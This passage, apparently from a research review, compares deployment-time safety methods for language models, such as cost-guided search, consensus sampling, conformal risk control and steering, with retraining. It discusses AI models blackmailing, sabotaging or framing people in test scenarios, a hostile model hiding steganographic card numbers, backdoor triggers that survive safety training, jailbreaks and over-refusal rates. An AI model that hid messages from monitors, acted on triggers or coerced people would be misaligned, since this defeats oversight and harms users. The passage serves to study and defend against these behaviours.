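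The actual software has to search for a safe answer. It generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. If no continuation looks safe, it tries once more, avoiding tokens that have already failed. If that also fails, it continues with the unsafe ones. Giving a fixed refusal at this point instead would keep its answers within the budget, but would help fewer users.

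The search can also use a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion weights that predicts whether an unfinished answer will end up within the budget. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on answers from the unaltered model, and its predictions can be wrong.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained for safety. The table shows the share of answers that stayed within the budget.

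| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| Best-of-200 with the same budget rule | 60.07% | 97.76% |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but about 9% of Alpaca's answers still went over a budget that the ideal policy would never exceed. Beaver's result doesn't prove a failure rate of zero either, because even success on all 3,400 test prompts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 1,100. With the critic, the search also increased the time per answer from 1.1 seconds to 71 for Alpaca and from 1.2 to 39 for Beaver.

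The bigger problem is that Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to grade the results. If the model wrongly scores a harmful answer as harmless, that answer counts as safe in both the search and the grading. As with best-of-N, a search through many candidates is likely to find such errors.

The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative, but the average costs in the experiments were below zero. If negative costs add to the budget, a long stretch of harmless text could offset a harmful passage. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so the results don't show how well the method works against users who try to fool the cost model.

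### A limit on the average

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, has a more modest aim. It limits the average cost over all requests to a budget τ, and otherwise tries to get the highest reward while staying close to the reference model. It does this by giving each answer the score

r − λc

where r is the answer's reward, c is its cost and λ is the price of harm. With λ = 2, an answer with reward 5 and cost 1 scores 3, and beats an answer with reward 6 and cost 2, which scores 2.

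For any fixed λ, the best policy is the tilted distribution that best-of-N approximates, with r − λc in place of the reward. The proof shows that the average cost under this policy never increases as λ rises, so the software can find the right λ by binary search, repeatedly trying a value in the middle of a range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. If the best policy for the unaltered reward already meets the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, the right λ is the one at which the average cost equals τ, since a higher λ would sacrifice reward unnecessarily. The proof assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below τ.

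The researchers estimated λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They also prove a limit on the error in this estimate, but the theorem requires far too many answers to be useful here. Even if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and both β and the highest λ considered are 1, it requires more than nine million answers per prompt.

The estimate worked well in practice. The cost model in these tests gives safer answers lower scores, which can be negative. With Llama 3.2 3B and best-of-20, a budget of −4 led to λ = 0.605 and an average cost of −4.131. A budget of −4.5 required a λ of 17.4, and no λ could meet a budget of −5. The researchers chose λ from the high end of its likely range in case real requests differed from the calibration prompts.

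The theorem is about the tilted distribution, so it holds only approximately for best-of-N, and the researchers warn that best-of-N should use at least as many samples as the calibration did. The same score can also guide text generation token by token, but the researchers call that method a heuristic.

Even if the average is exactly right, individual answers can fail badly. Ninety-nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 95 have an average of −4, which meets the budget. The failures can also be concentrated in one group. If one pharmacy customer in 100 asks about blood thinners, all of those customers could get the harmful answer. If costs could never be negative, then with an average of 1, at most one answer in 100 could have a cost of 100. The researchers note that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

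It is also unclear how much safer the answers became. GPT-4o-mini's harmlessness ratings for the best-of-N answers hardly changed between λ = 0 and the calibrated λ. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini confuses harmlessness with helpfulness, citing a correlation of 0.73 between its two ratings, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models they prefer. They may be right, but then the clearest evidence for the improvement comes from another cost model.

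### Safety from agreement between models

There may be some harms that no cost function can detect. For example, a model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography). *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) points out that some of these messages are provably undetectable by inspection. The paper's method checks whether several models could plausibly have produced the output, rather than judging the output itself.

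The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the software picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it. It then calculates the probability that each of the k models would give this answer, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects the answer, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, which means that the user gets no answer.

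Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, so k = 3 and s = 2. The safe models give a certain harmful answer with probabilities 0.0001 and 0.0003, and the hostile third model gives it with probability 0.9. The software draws this answer in about 30% of rounds but accepts it with probability 0.0002/0.3001, or about 0.07%. Each round therefore returns the harmful answer with probability 0.0002, which is the average for the two safe models.

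The general proof follows the same steps. The chance of drawing an answer in a round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s lowest. The risk of a round is the sum of these averages over all harmful answers. For each answer, the s lowest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities from the s safest models, so the risk of a round is at most the average risk of those models. With R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average.

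If the safe models' total risks are 0.0001 and 0.0003 and R is 10, the bound is 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002, whatever the third model does. If the operator picked one of the three models at random each time, a hostile model could make a third of all answers harmful. Best-of-N has a similar bound, but that bound is a multiple of the risk of the single model that best-of-N draws from, which might be the hostile one.

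### The price of agreement

The method often has to abstain. If Z is the chance that a round returns any answer at all, the software abstains with probability

(1 − Z)^R

Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the lower of their two probabilities for each possible answer, added up over all answers. Identical models overlap by 100%. In the example with three models, Z is at least half the overlap between the safe ones. If they overlap by 20%, Z is at least 10%, and the software abstains at most 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

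Long answers rarely overlap that much. Suppose the two safe models each write ten sentences, choosing each sentence from ten equally likely wordings, five of which they share. They overlap by half on each sentence but by only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, on the whole answer. If the hostile model never writes these answers, Z is about 0.05%, and the software abstains more than 99% of the time. For the software to answer even half of all requests, R would have to be over 1,000, which would raise the bound on harm from 0.002 to more than 0.2.

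Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using the method for short or tightly specified outputs, where models agree more often. It would suit the pharmacy's order form, with a product code and a number from 1 to 3, much better than medical advice. The researchers also suggest training models to stay close to a small, trusted one. In either case, the software needs each model's exact probability for an answer, which many commercial services don't provide.

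The main test of consensus sampling used images from three sources. Two were ordinary copies of a model called Janus-Pro-7B, and the third was a copy that hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts, and the share of abstentions fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. But the two safe sources overlapped completely because they were the same model, so the test shows that the software works as designed but doesn't show how often separately trained models would agree.

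The method also protects against some attacks much better than others. Planting a backdoor (a secret trigger for bad behaviour) in one of the three models achieves very little, because the other two won't share it. But a jailbreak that works on all three makes even the safe models riskier, which raises the bound.

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over many requests. At a risk of 0.002 per answer, 1,000 requests could produce two harmful answers on average. A hostile model could also split a secret message across several answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, or about 3.5 bits at R = 10. Each card number in their test took up 67 bits, so the bound would not rule out leaking one over 20 answers.

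### Removing the abstentions

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up from a month later, changes the method so that it always answers. If all R rounds fail, the software chooses from the rejected answers. Its risk is then at most

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that an answer chosen this way is harmful. The follow-up argues that the added term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z is reasonably large, but with the ten-sentence answers and R = 10, the added term is almost equal to ρ.

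A hostile model could also make ρ very high. The software takes the s rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and picks the one with the largest sum of its k − s highest model probabilities. With three models, two of them safe, this sum is just the highest probability that any one model gives the answer. A hostile model that always writes the same harmful answer gives it a probability of 100%, so in the ten-sentence example the software would return this answer about 98% of the time. A different rule could not remove the problem entirely, because Kalai and colleagues prove that any method that never abstains must, in the worst case, multiply the risk by at least 1/Z, which is about 2,000 here.

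The follow-up reports a fivefold improvement in safety, which it measures as the share of requests answered by a safe model. In simulations where the unsafe models worked together, this share rose from 1.45% to 67.9%. But the share answered by an unsafe model also rose, from 15.6% to 32.1%, because the original method had abstained on 82.95% of requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a missing answer is worse than a risky one, which it usually isn't for a question about drug doses.

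### The copyright result

Consensus sampling grew out of a method for preventing language models from copying protected works. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data into two parts and trained a model on each. If no work appears in both parts, then for any given book, at least one of the models was trained without it. They combined the two models so that no text becomes much more likely than under the model trained without the book. That model might produce a short phrase from the book by chance, but almost certainly not a whole page.

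In this case, the operator can make the main assumption true by sorting the data carefully. There is no equivalent way to ensure that at least one model is safe in general. Kalai and colleagues add that experiments on copyright found very little overlap between models, even those trained with the same method.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the copyright definition and still let users extract a work word for word. The definition gives no guarantee across multiple prompts. It can also fail on a single prompt that depends on the work, even if the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The bound on each answer still holds, but it doesn't limit what a user can do with the system as a whole.

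### Calibrating on past requests

Conformal risk control relies on a sample of past requests whose answers people have checked. It does not require a safe model or a correct cost function.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a confidence score for each answer and passes the customer to a pharmacist whenever the score is below a threshold. The loss is 1 if the customer gets a wrong answer from the assistant, and 0 otherwise. The pharmacy collects n checked requests and picks the lowest threshold at which

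(total loss on the n requests + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable risk. With 999 requests and α = 5%, the threshold must leave at most 49 wrong answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the theorem, which is that the expected loss on the next request is at most α.

If the pharmacy already knew the outcome of the next request, it could pick the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 requests was at most 5%. If the requests are exchangeable, meaning that they could equally well have come in any order, the new one is like a random pick from the 1,000, so its expected loss would be at most 5%. The pharmacy doesn't know the outcome, so it adds 1 to the total loss, as if the new answer will be wrong. This can raise the threshold but not lower it, and a higher threshold can't increase the loss.

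The guarantee requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, shows that without this condition the risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The standard fix, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes, is to replace each loss with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system much too cautious.

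The 5% is a share of all requests, including those that go to the pharmacist. If the assistant answers only a tenth of requests itself, half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the 5%. It is also an average over different kinds of request, so the assistant could do much worse on questions about children's medicines and still meet the target.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a related guarantee that limits the error rate among the answers the model actually gives, and holds for at least 90% of calibration samples. Such a guarantee can require many abstentions. If the model's overall error rate is μ, it must abstain on at least

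(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of requests. The reason is simple arithmetic. If the model abstains on a share a of requests, at most all of those would have been errors, and at most a share α of the rest are. So μ ≤ a + α(1 − a), which rearranges to the formula.

A 72-billion-weight model had a 24% error rate at finding names in news text. To reduce that to 10%, it would have to skip at least 15.6% of the texts, even if its confidence score perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Real scores are less accurate, so it would have to skip more. At strict targets, the best of three statistical tests could certify only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, task, score and target that Kotte tried.

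Some methods apply the same idea to parts of an answer, splitting it into separate claims and deleting those below the threshold. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model often has to rewrite the remaining claims so that they read well, and may invent new ones when it does. The guarantee covers the remaining claims but not the rewritten text.

### When requests stop looking like the past

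Conformal guarantees depend on new requests resembling the calibration sample. Kotte applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target. With these thresholds, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. An adaptive version, which changes the threshold as results come in, did no better. But the adaptive rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after a bad answer instead of raising it, so this result is hard to interpret.

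In another test, a monitor that learned the correct outcome of every request certified none of the 16 cases. An operator could probably detect this kind of change by having people check a random sample of new requests, including some the model declined to answer.

The guarantee can also break when the requests stay the same but the system changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows that this can happen after a change in the precision of the model's stored numbers or in sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Changing the temperature alters the confidence scores, so a threshold set under the old configuration may no longer give the same error rate. A steering vector or a new system prompt could also break the guarantee.

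An adversary can cause a shift on purpose. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that exploits models' tendency to conform to others' opinions. A standard correction for changes in the mix of questions gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new requests, but it doesn't help here because the attack leaves the question unchanged.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a method whose guarantee covers the several sources of requests used for calibration and any mixture of them. If the operator has calibrated on three kinds of jailbreak, the guarantee holds however often attackers use each one. It doesn't cover a fourth kind unless that kind is a mixture of the other three.

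Some methods assume nothing about future requests. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which adjusts the system's caution after each observed loss and limits the long-run average loss. This works for frequent, minor mistakes that someone notices quickly. It is a poor defence against fatal advice, because the system becomes more careful only after the harm.

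### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares what each proof limits and what it assumes. For InferenceGuard and LARA, the table describes the ideal policy in the theorem, which the software only approximates.

| Method | What the proof limits | What has to be true | Does it hold against a hostile user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard | The total cost of every answer | The cost function is right, and the search finds the best answer | Only if the cost function is right about the attack too |
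| LARA | The average cost over all requests | The cost function is right, and requests resemble the calibration prompts | No |
| Consensus sampling | The risk on each prompt, as a multiple of the safest models' risk | At least s models are safe on that prompt | Only if the attack fails on at least s models |
| Conformal risk control | The average loss over all requests | Requests and configuration match the calibration, and people checked the answers correctly | No |

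An operator can check some of these assumptions more easily than others. The pharmacy could ask a pharmacist to review 200 random conversations a month and compare the error rate with the conformal target. Reviewers can test a cost function in the same way, but a search through thousands of candidates may find errors in the function that don't appear in ordinary answers. The assumption behind consensus sampling is the hardest to check because the method is meant to stop harms that nobody can see. Using models from different developers makes a shared flaw less likely, but it also tends to reduce the overlap.

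The pharmacy could combine the methods, using InferenceGuard to write an answer and a conformal threshold to decide whether to show it. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) treats it as an open question how separate checks on each stage can control the risk of the whole procedure. If a request passes through two stages and each has a 5% chance of causing a failure, the total chance of failure can be as high as 10%. The pharmacy would also have to calibrate the threshold on answers that InferenceGuard had written, because a threshold calibrated on the unaltered model's answers would carry no guarantee for the new ones.

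## What does leaving the weights alone preserve, and what does it leave in place?

The proofs behind InferenceGuard, LARA and consensus sampling rely on assumptions about costs and probabilities, not on whether anyone has changed the weights, so they would hold equally well for a retrained model. Frozen weights do guarantee that an operator can restore the original model by removing the added method.

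### What follows from the definition

Suppose the pharmacy steers its assistant and later sets the strength α to zero. Then h′ = h + αv becomes h′ = h, so the model computes exactly the same probabilities as before steering. Deleting a system prompt or a token penalty also restores the original probabilities. This is true however well or badly the method worked.

Undoing the change restores the model but doesn't reverse what the model has already done. The assistant may have placed orders, and customers have read its answers. In a conversation that began while the change was active, the earlier replies remain in the input and continue to affect later ones. The operator would have to start a new conversation to get the original behaviour.

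An auditor can also check that the stored model is the file the developer released. Software computes the stored file's hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and compares it with the released file's hash. If someone has retrained the model or swapped it for another, the hashes will differ. But the system prompt, steering vector and filters are not in that file, so a matching hash gives no information about them. To verify the whole configuration, the auditor would have to hash those too and check that the software uses them.

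A deployment-time method also can't overwrite what the model has learned, although it can make an ability unavailable while the method is running. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes vectors that steer a model to judge an argument by its logic, whether or not the conclusion is believable. The steering sharply reduced performance on tests of factual knowledge. The facts are still in the weights, so the model can use them again once the steering stops.

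Retraining can be reversible too, if the developer keeps a copy of the old weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. LoRA makes this easier, because it leaves the original weights W alone and stores the change as two small matrices (grids of numbers), A and B:

W′ = W + BA

Leaving out BA restores W exactly.

Undoing one round of training with another is much less reliable. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had picked up harmful behaviour from a narrow dataset wrongly described a photograph as a skydiving scene, and a judge model gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, the model's answer was judgmental and stereotyped, and still scored 55.

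### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how little training this can take. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had answered almost no harmful requests had attack success rates as high as 85.7%. In a separate test of general knowledge, the same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%. A developer who tested only the model's abilities could easily miss the weakened refusals.

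Guo and colleagues compared the examples that pushed the weights most strongly in a direction that conflicts with safety training, those that did so least, and a random selection. All three groups did similar damage, which counts against the explanation that a few unusual examples were responsible. Removing those examples would not have prevented the damage.

They then looked for the lost refusals inside the model. At each layer, they calculated

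margin = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any compliance token

for the first token of the answer. In the safe model, the margin became positive near the last layer, so a refusal won. After fine-tuning, the refusal logits still rose through the later layers, but the compliance logits rose earlier and went higher. The fine-tuning had not erased the tendency to refuse, only outweighed it. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals, and simply adding a fixed refusal-style opening could halve attack success with no further training.

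In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less damage from ordinary harmless data in experiments on small Llama and Qwen models. Refusals weakened much more when training taught a model to answer harmless requests it had tended to refuse. The model sometimes learned to refuse less in general, and so answered harmful requests too.

The two studies used different models, data and training settings, and 85.7% was a worst case. Guo and colleagues also taught some of their models to refuse with their own safety training, which may be easier to disturb than a large developer's. But Wang and colleagues' explanation fits well with the compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues built to reduce needless refusals. Steering and fine-tuning can both fail in this way, and the main difference is that an operator can switch the vector off.

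Developers can protect refusals during fine-tuning, but this can lower accuracy on the task being trained. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful data did. The method it proposes kept much more of the models' safety. In a harder test, which used harmful training data and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy on school mathematics was 63.5% with the protection and 72.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

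### Suppressing an answer and removing an ability

An operator who leaves the weights alone also keeps everything in them that might do harm. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, distinguishes between what dangerous knowledge a model has and whether it will share it. A model that can reason like a trained chemist will also understand explosives. The pharmacy's assistant needs to know which drugs are dangerous together so that it can warn people.

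Deployment-time methods change the model's willingness but not its weights. When the operator lowered the logit of "take", the weights still gave that token a probability of 30% before the penalty was applied. The same would have been true if the operator had set the final probability to exactly zero. A hard rule is stricter than a penalty while it runs, but both stop having any effect once they are removed.

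A useful test of whether an ability has been suppressed or removed is how much training it takes to get it back. An ability suppressed by a prompt, a steering vector or a filter can be recovered without any training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back harmful answers that had been refused, so safety training had mostly suppressed those answers too. An ability is gone in a stronger sense if someone would have to teach it to the model again from the beginning.

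Tendencies from training stay in place as well, which is probably why OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o after changing its prompt.

A backdoor is worse, because the operator may not know there is anything to suppress. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one request in 10,000, but to 90% of requests that contain a secret phrase. On ordinary requests, best-of-10 returns a harmful answer at most 0.1% of the time, however bad the reward model is. With the phrase, all ten answers are harmful 35% of the time, and best-of-10 then returns a harmful answer even with a perfect reward model. A steering vector built from ordinary requests might not affect the triggered behaviour at all, and tests without the phrase would not reveal this.

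Retraining may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when their input contained a trigger, and found that the behaviour could survive later safety training.

### Anyone with the weights can leave out the added layer

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's system prompt, steering vector or filters, and doesn't need a jailbreak to do so. These measures are easy to remove, which helps the downloader as much as it helps an honest operator.

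A developer could build a steering vector into the file by adding αv to a layer's bias, a list of numbers that the layer adds for every token. Many layers can include one, and the change has the same effect as steering at that point. But it alters the weights, so it is no longer a deployment-time method, and anyone who works out v can subtract it.

Forkast reports that the 1.4 terabytes of weights of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can run on machines with no outside connection, where no central party can control them. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model, warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

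Anzen Research, an independent auditor, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with a filter active and on another company's servers without the filter, and the results differed materially. The filter may account for only part of the difference, because the model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not on the other company's servers. Still, a safety score from the developer's own service is a poor guide to what people can do with the downloaded weights.

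### Kimi K3.1 Pro: taking the material out of training

For its next model, Moonshot tried to reduce the ability itself. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's finding that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among those used for reinforcement learning. Before the open release, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

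Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

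The cuts reversed only about a sixth of the gain since Kimi K3. They doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, so a test with harder tasks might have shown a larger effect. But the model still passed 81% of the tasks, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. A model that can find a flaw in order to fix it has most of what it needs to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted the model to still be able to find and fix flaws.

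A filter on Moonshot's own service might have blocked far more, but only for people who use that service. The 9.5-point reduction applies to every copy of the model. Someone could probably reverse it by training the model's nearly three trillion weights on security material, but that would take far more money and skill than deleting a prompt. For an open model, a small reduction made in the weights can therefore be worth more than a large one made by a filter or prompt. Moonshot wanted to avoid making freely available models more capable than closed ones already were, not to remove the capability completely, and it argued that open access also helps defenders.

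A cleaner separation may be possible if developers plan for it from the beginning. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to confine knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to particular modules of a model, which an operator can switch on or off. Switching a module off would only suppress the knowledge for someone who has the whole model file, because the file would still contain it. Leaving the module out of the published file would come closer to removing the knowledge, provided the rest of the model had not learned the same things.

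### Does training do better?

Training can make good behaviour part of the model, but the behaviour may appear only in situations like those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions in 22% of runs.

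The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new training answers under a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and deleted that prompt before training. The rate fell to about 3%. The system prompt, a deployment-time method, had helped them write better training data, and the effect remained without it.

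However, training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader audit. Such training is arguably worse than none, because it makes the test less able to detect a problem that remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had none.

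Training carried over much better when it used ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Although the assistant in these conversations had no tools and no dilemma of its own, the dataset matched the best results on the agent scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should act), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

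In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a related test, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on what it learned about AI characters from its original training text, including science fiction. So training can also leave an old tendency in place, which a single word in the prompt can bring out.

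Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their first attempt failed in the same way and they found that their better method depended on careful choice of data. But they worked mainly with smaller Claude models from 2025. Lindsey wrote seven months after they did, when newer models had already attacked real people's systems, so Lindsey's assessment is probably the better guide to how alignment training usually turns out.

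The result of fine-tuning can also depend on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models, each on documents about a different specification of how a model should behave. They then gave both models the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a fine-tuning dataset from the dataset alone.

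Training can work well and quickly on a problem that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems and also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents had public benchmarks to work against for all ten problems, but there would be no such benchmark for a backdoor or an unsuspected tendency.

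### Comparisons on the same model and test

Few studies directly compare deployment-time methods with fine-tuning. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts.

The work on judging arguments by their logic is an exception. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a penalty when a conclusion's believability affects the model's judgement. The prompt told the model to reason step by step.

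| Model | Method | English | Languages with a lot of training text | Languages with little training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Steering | 94.99 | 85.43 | 65.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 98.57 | 84.63 | 70.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompt | 81.65 | 57.73 | 55.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering | 98.25 | 89.65 | 76.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fine-tuning | 98.78 | 93.39 | 76.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompt | 69.92 | 58.54 | 53.58 |

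Fine-tuning did better than steering in five of the six comparisons, but by less than five points each time. Steering beat the prompt by 10 to 31 points, although prompting usually does better when the aim is to make a model mention some concept. The comparisons tested reasoning, so they don't show which method would make a model safer.

Results on safety are more mixed. On harmful requests, Hu and colleagues' token-by-token guidance beat the developer's training for two Qwen models but not for Llama. In the MACHIAVELLI games, training with an artificial conscience worked better than blending action probabilities.

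Steering can also do as much harm as training, as Cao and colleagues found with their vector derived from insecure code. But an operator could remove that vector afterwards and have the original model back, with its refusals and everything else it had learned.

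## Do safety tests of the original model still count after the change?

When the pharmacy adds a steering vector to a model that the developer has already tested, it starts running a configuration that nobody has tested. A measured failure rate is an average over the test requests x:

failure rate = average over x of (sum over harmful answers y of π(y|x))

The policy π depends on the system prompt, the steering vector and the sampling rules as well as the weights. If any of these changes, π changes, and the old average may no longer hold.

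Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much a system prompt can change safety test results. Anthropic gave the models the same harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from its chatbot, claude.ai. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model helped with and the percentage of harmless ones it refused.

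| Model | Harmful answers, no prompt | Harmful answers, claude.ai prompt | Needless refusals, no prompt | Needless refusals, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66 | 1.46 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.54 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the four models on harmful requests without a prompt, but practically tied for best with one. The prompt cut its harmful answers by a factor of eleven and Opus 5's by only 2.5, so an operator can't assume a standard reduction. The results without a prompt are the relevant ones for a company that builds on the bare model, unless it writes a similar prompt and tests it.

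The grading was strict, and many of Fable 5.1's failures were answers that declined the request but then gave related details meant to reduce harm, such as how to make an injection safer. These tests also did not include the classifiers that Anthropic runs in production.

A prompt can also make a model behave worse. In a separate honesty test, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to go along with a system prompt that pushed it to assert things it had said were false, such as that the moon landing was faked.

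### When an old result still sets a limit

An old test remains useful if the operator knows how much the change can raise the probability of each answer. Suppose that no answer to any request becomes more than M times as likely:

π_new(y|x) ≤ M × π_old(y|x)

Adding this up over the harmful answers and averaging over the requests gives

new failure rate ≤ M × old failure rate

Best-of-N satisfies the condition with M = N. If the pharmacy's model gave no harmful answers to 3,000 test requests, the pharmacy can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers on such requests is below about 0.1%, and therefore that the rate with best-of-10 is below about 1%. The factor of ten applies to the 0.1% bound because a measured rate of zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

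| Change | What the old test still limits |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | At most N times the old failure rate |
| Subtracting up to b from some logits | Each token at most e^b times as likely, so the limit grows exponentially with the length of the answer |
| Switching between two models | For each reply, at most the risk of the riskier model, given the same conversation |
| New system prompt | No general limit |
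| Steering vector | No useful general limit |

A vector added after the last layer would be a partial exception, because the operator could calculate how far it moves each logit. If no logit moves by more than Δ, no token becomes more than e^(2Δ) times as likely as before. But operators usually steer at earlier layers, and later layers can amplify the change in ways that are hard to predict.

A clean safety test of the original model can be poor evidence about the steered one. Unsteered Llama 2 7B complied with none of 400 harmful requests, which puts its true compliance rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. With a vector added to make it write JSON, the rate was at least fifteen times that limit.

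Tests of ability carry over better, but only when the model succeeds. If it completes a hacking task in one configuration, its weights are capable of that task whatever the prompt. If it fails, it might still succeed with another prompt or more attempts. This is a reason to test for dangerous abilities with few safeguards in place, as Anthropic often did for its system card by testing Mythos 5.1 instead of Fable 5.1.

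### Methods that interact

Testing each method separately is not enough, because their effects can add up. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 1, and a harmful request scores 2. A politeness vector and a formatting vector each lower the score by 0.6. With either vector alone, the score is 1.4 and the model still refuses, but with both it is 0.8 and the model complies.

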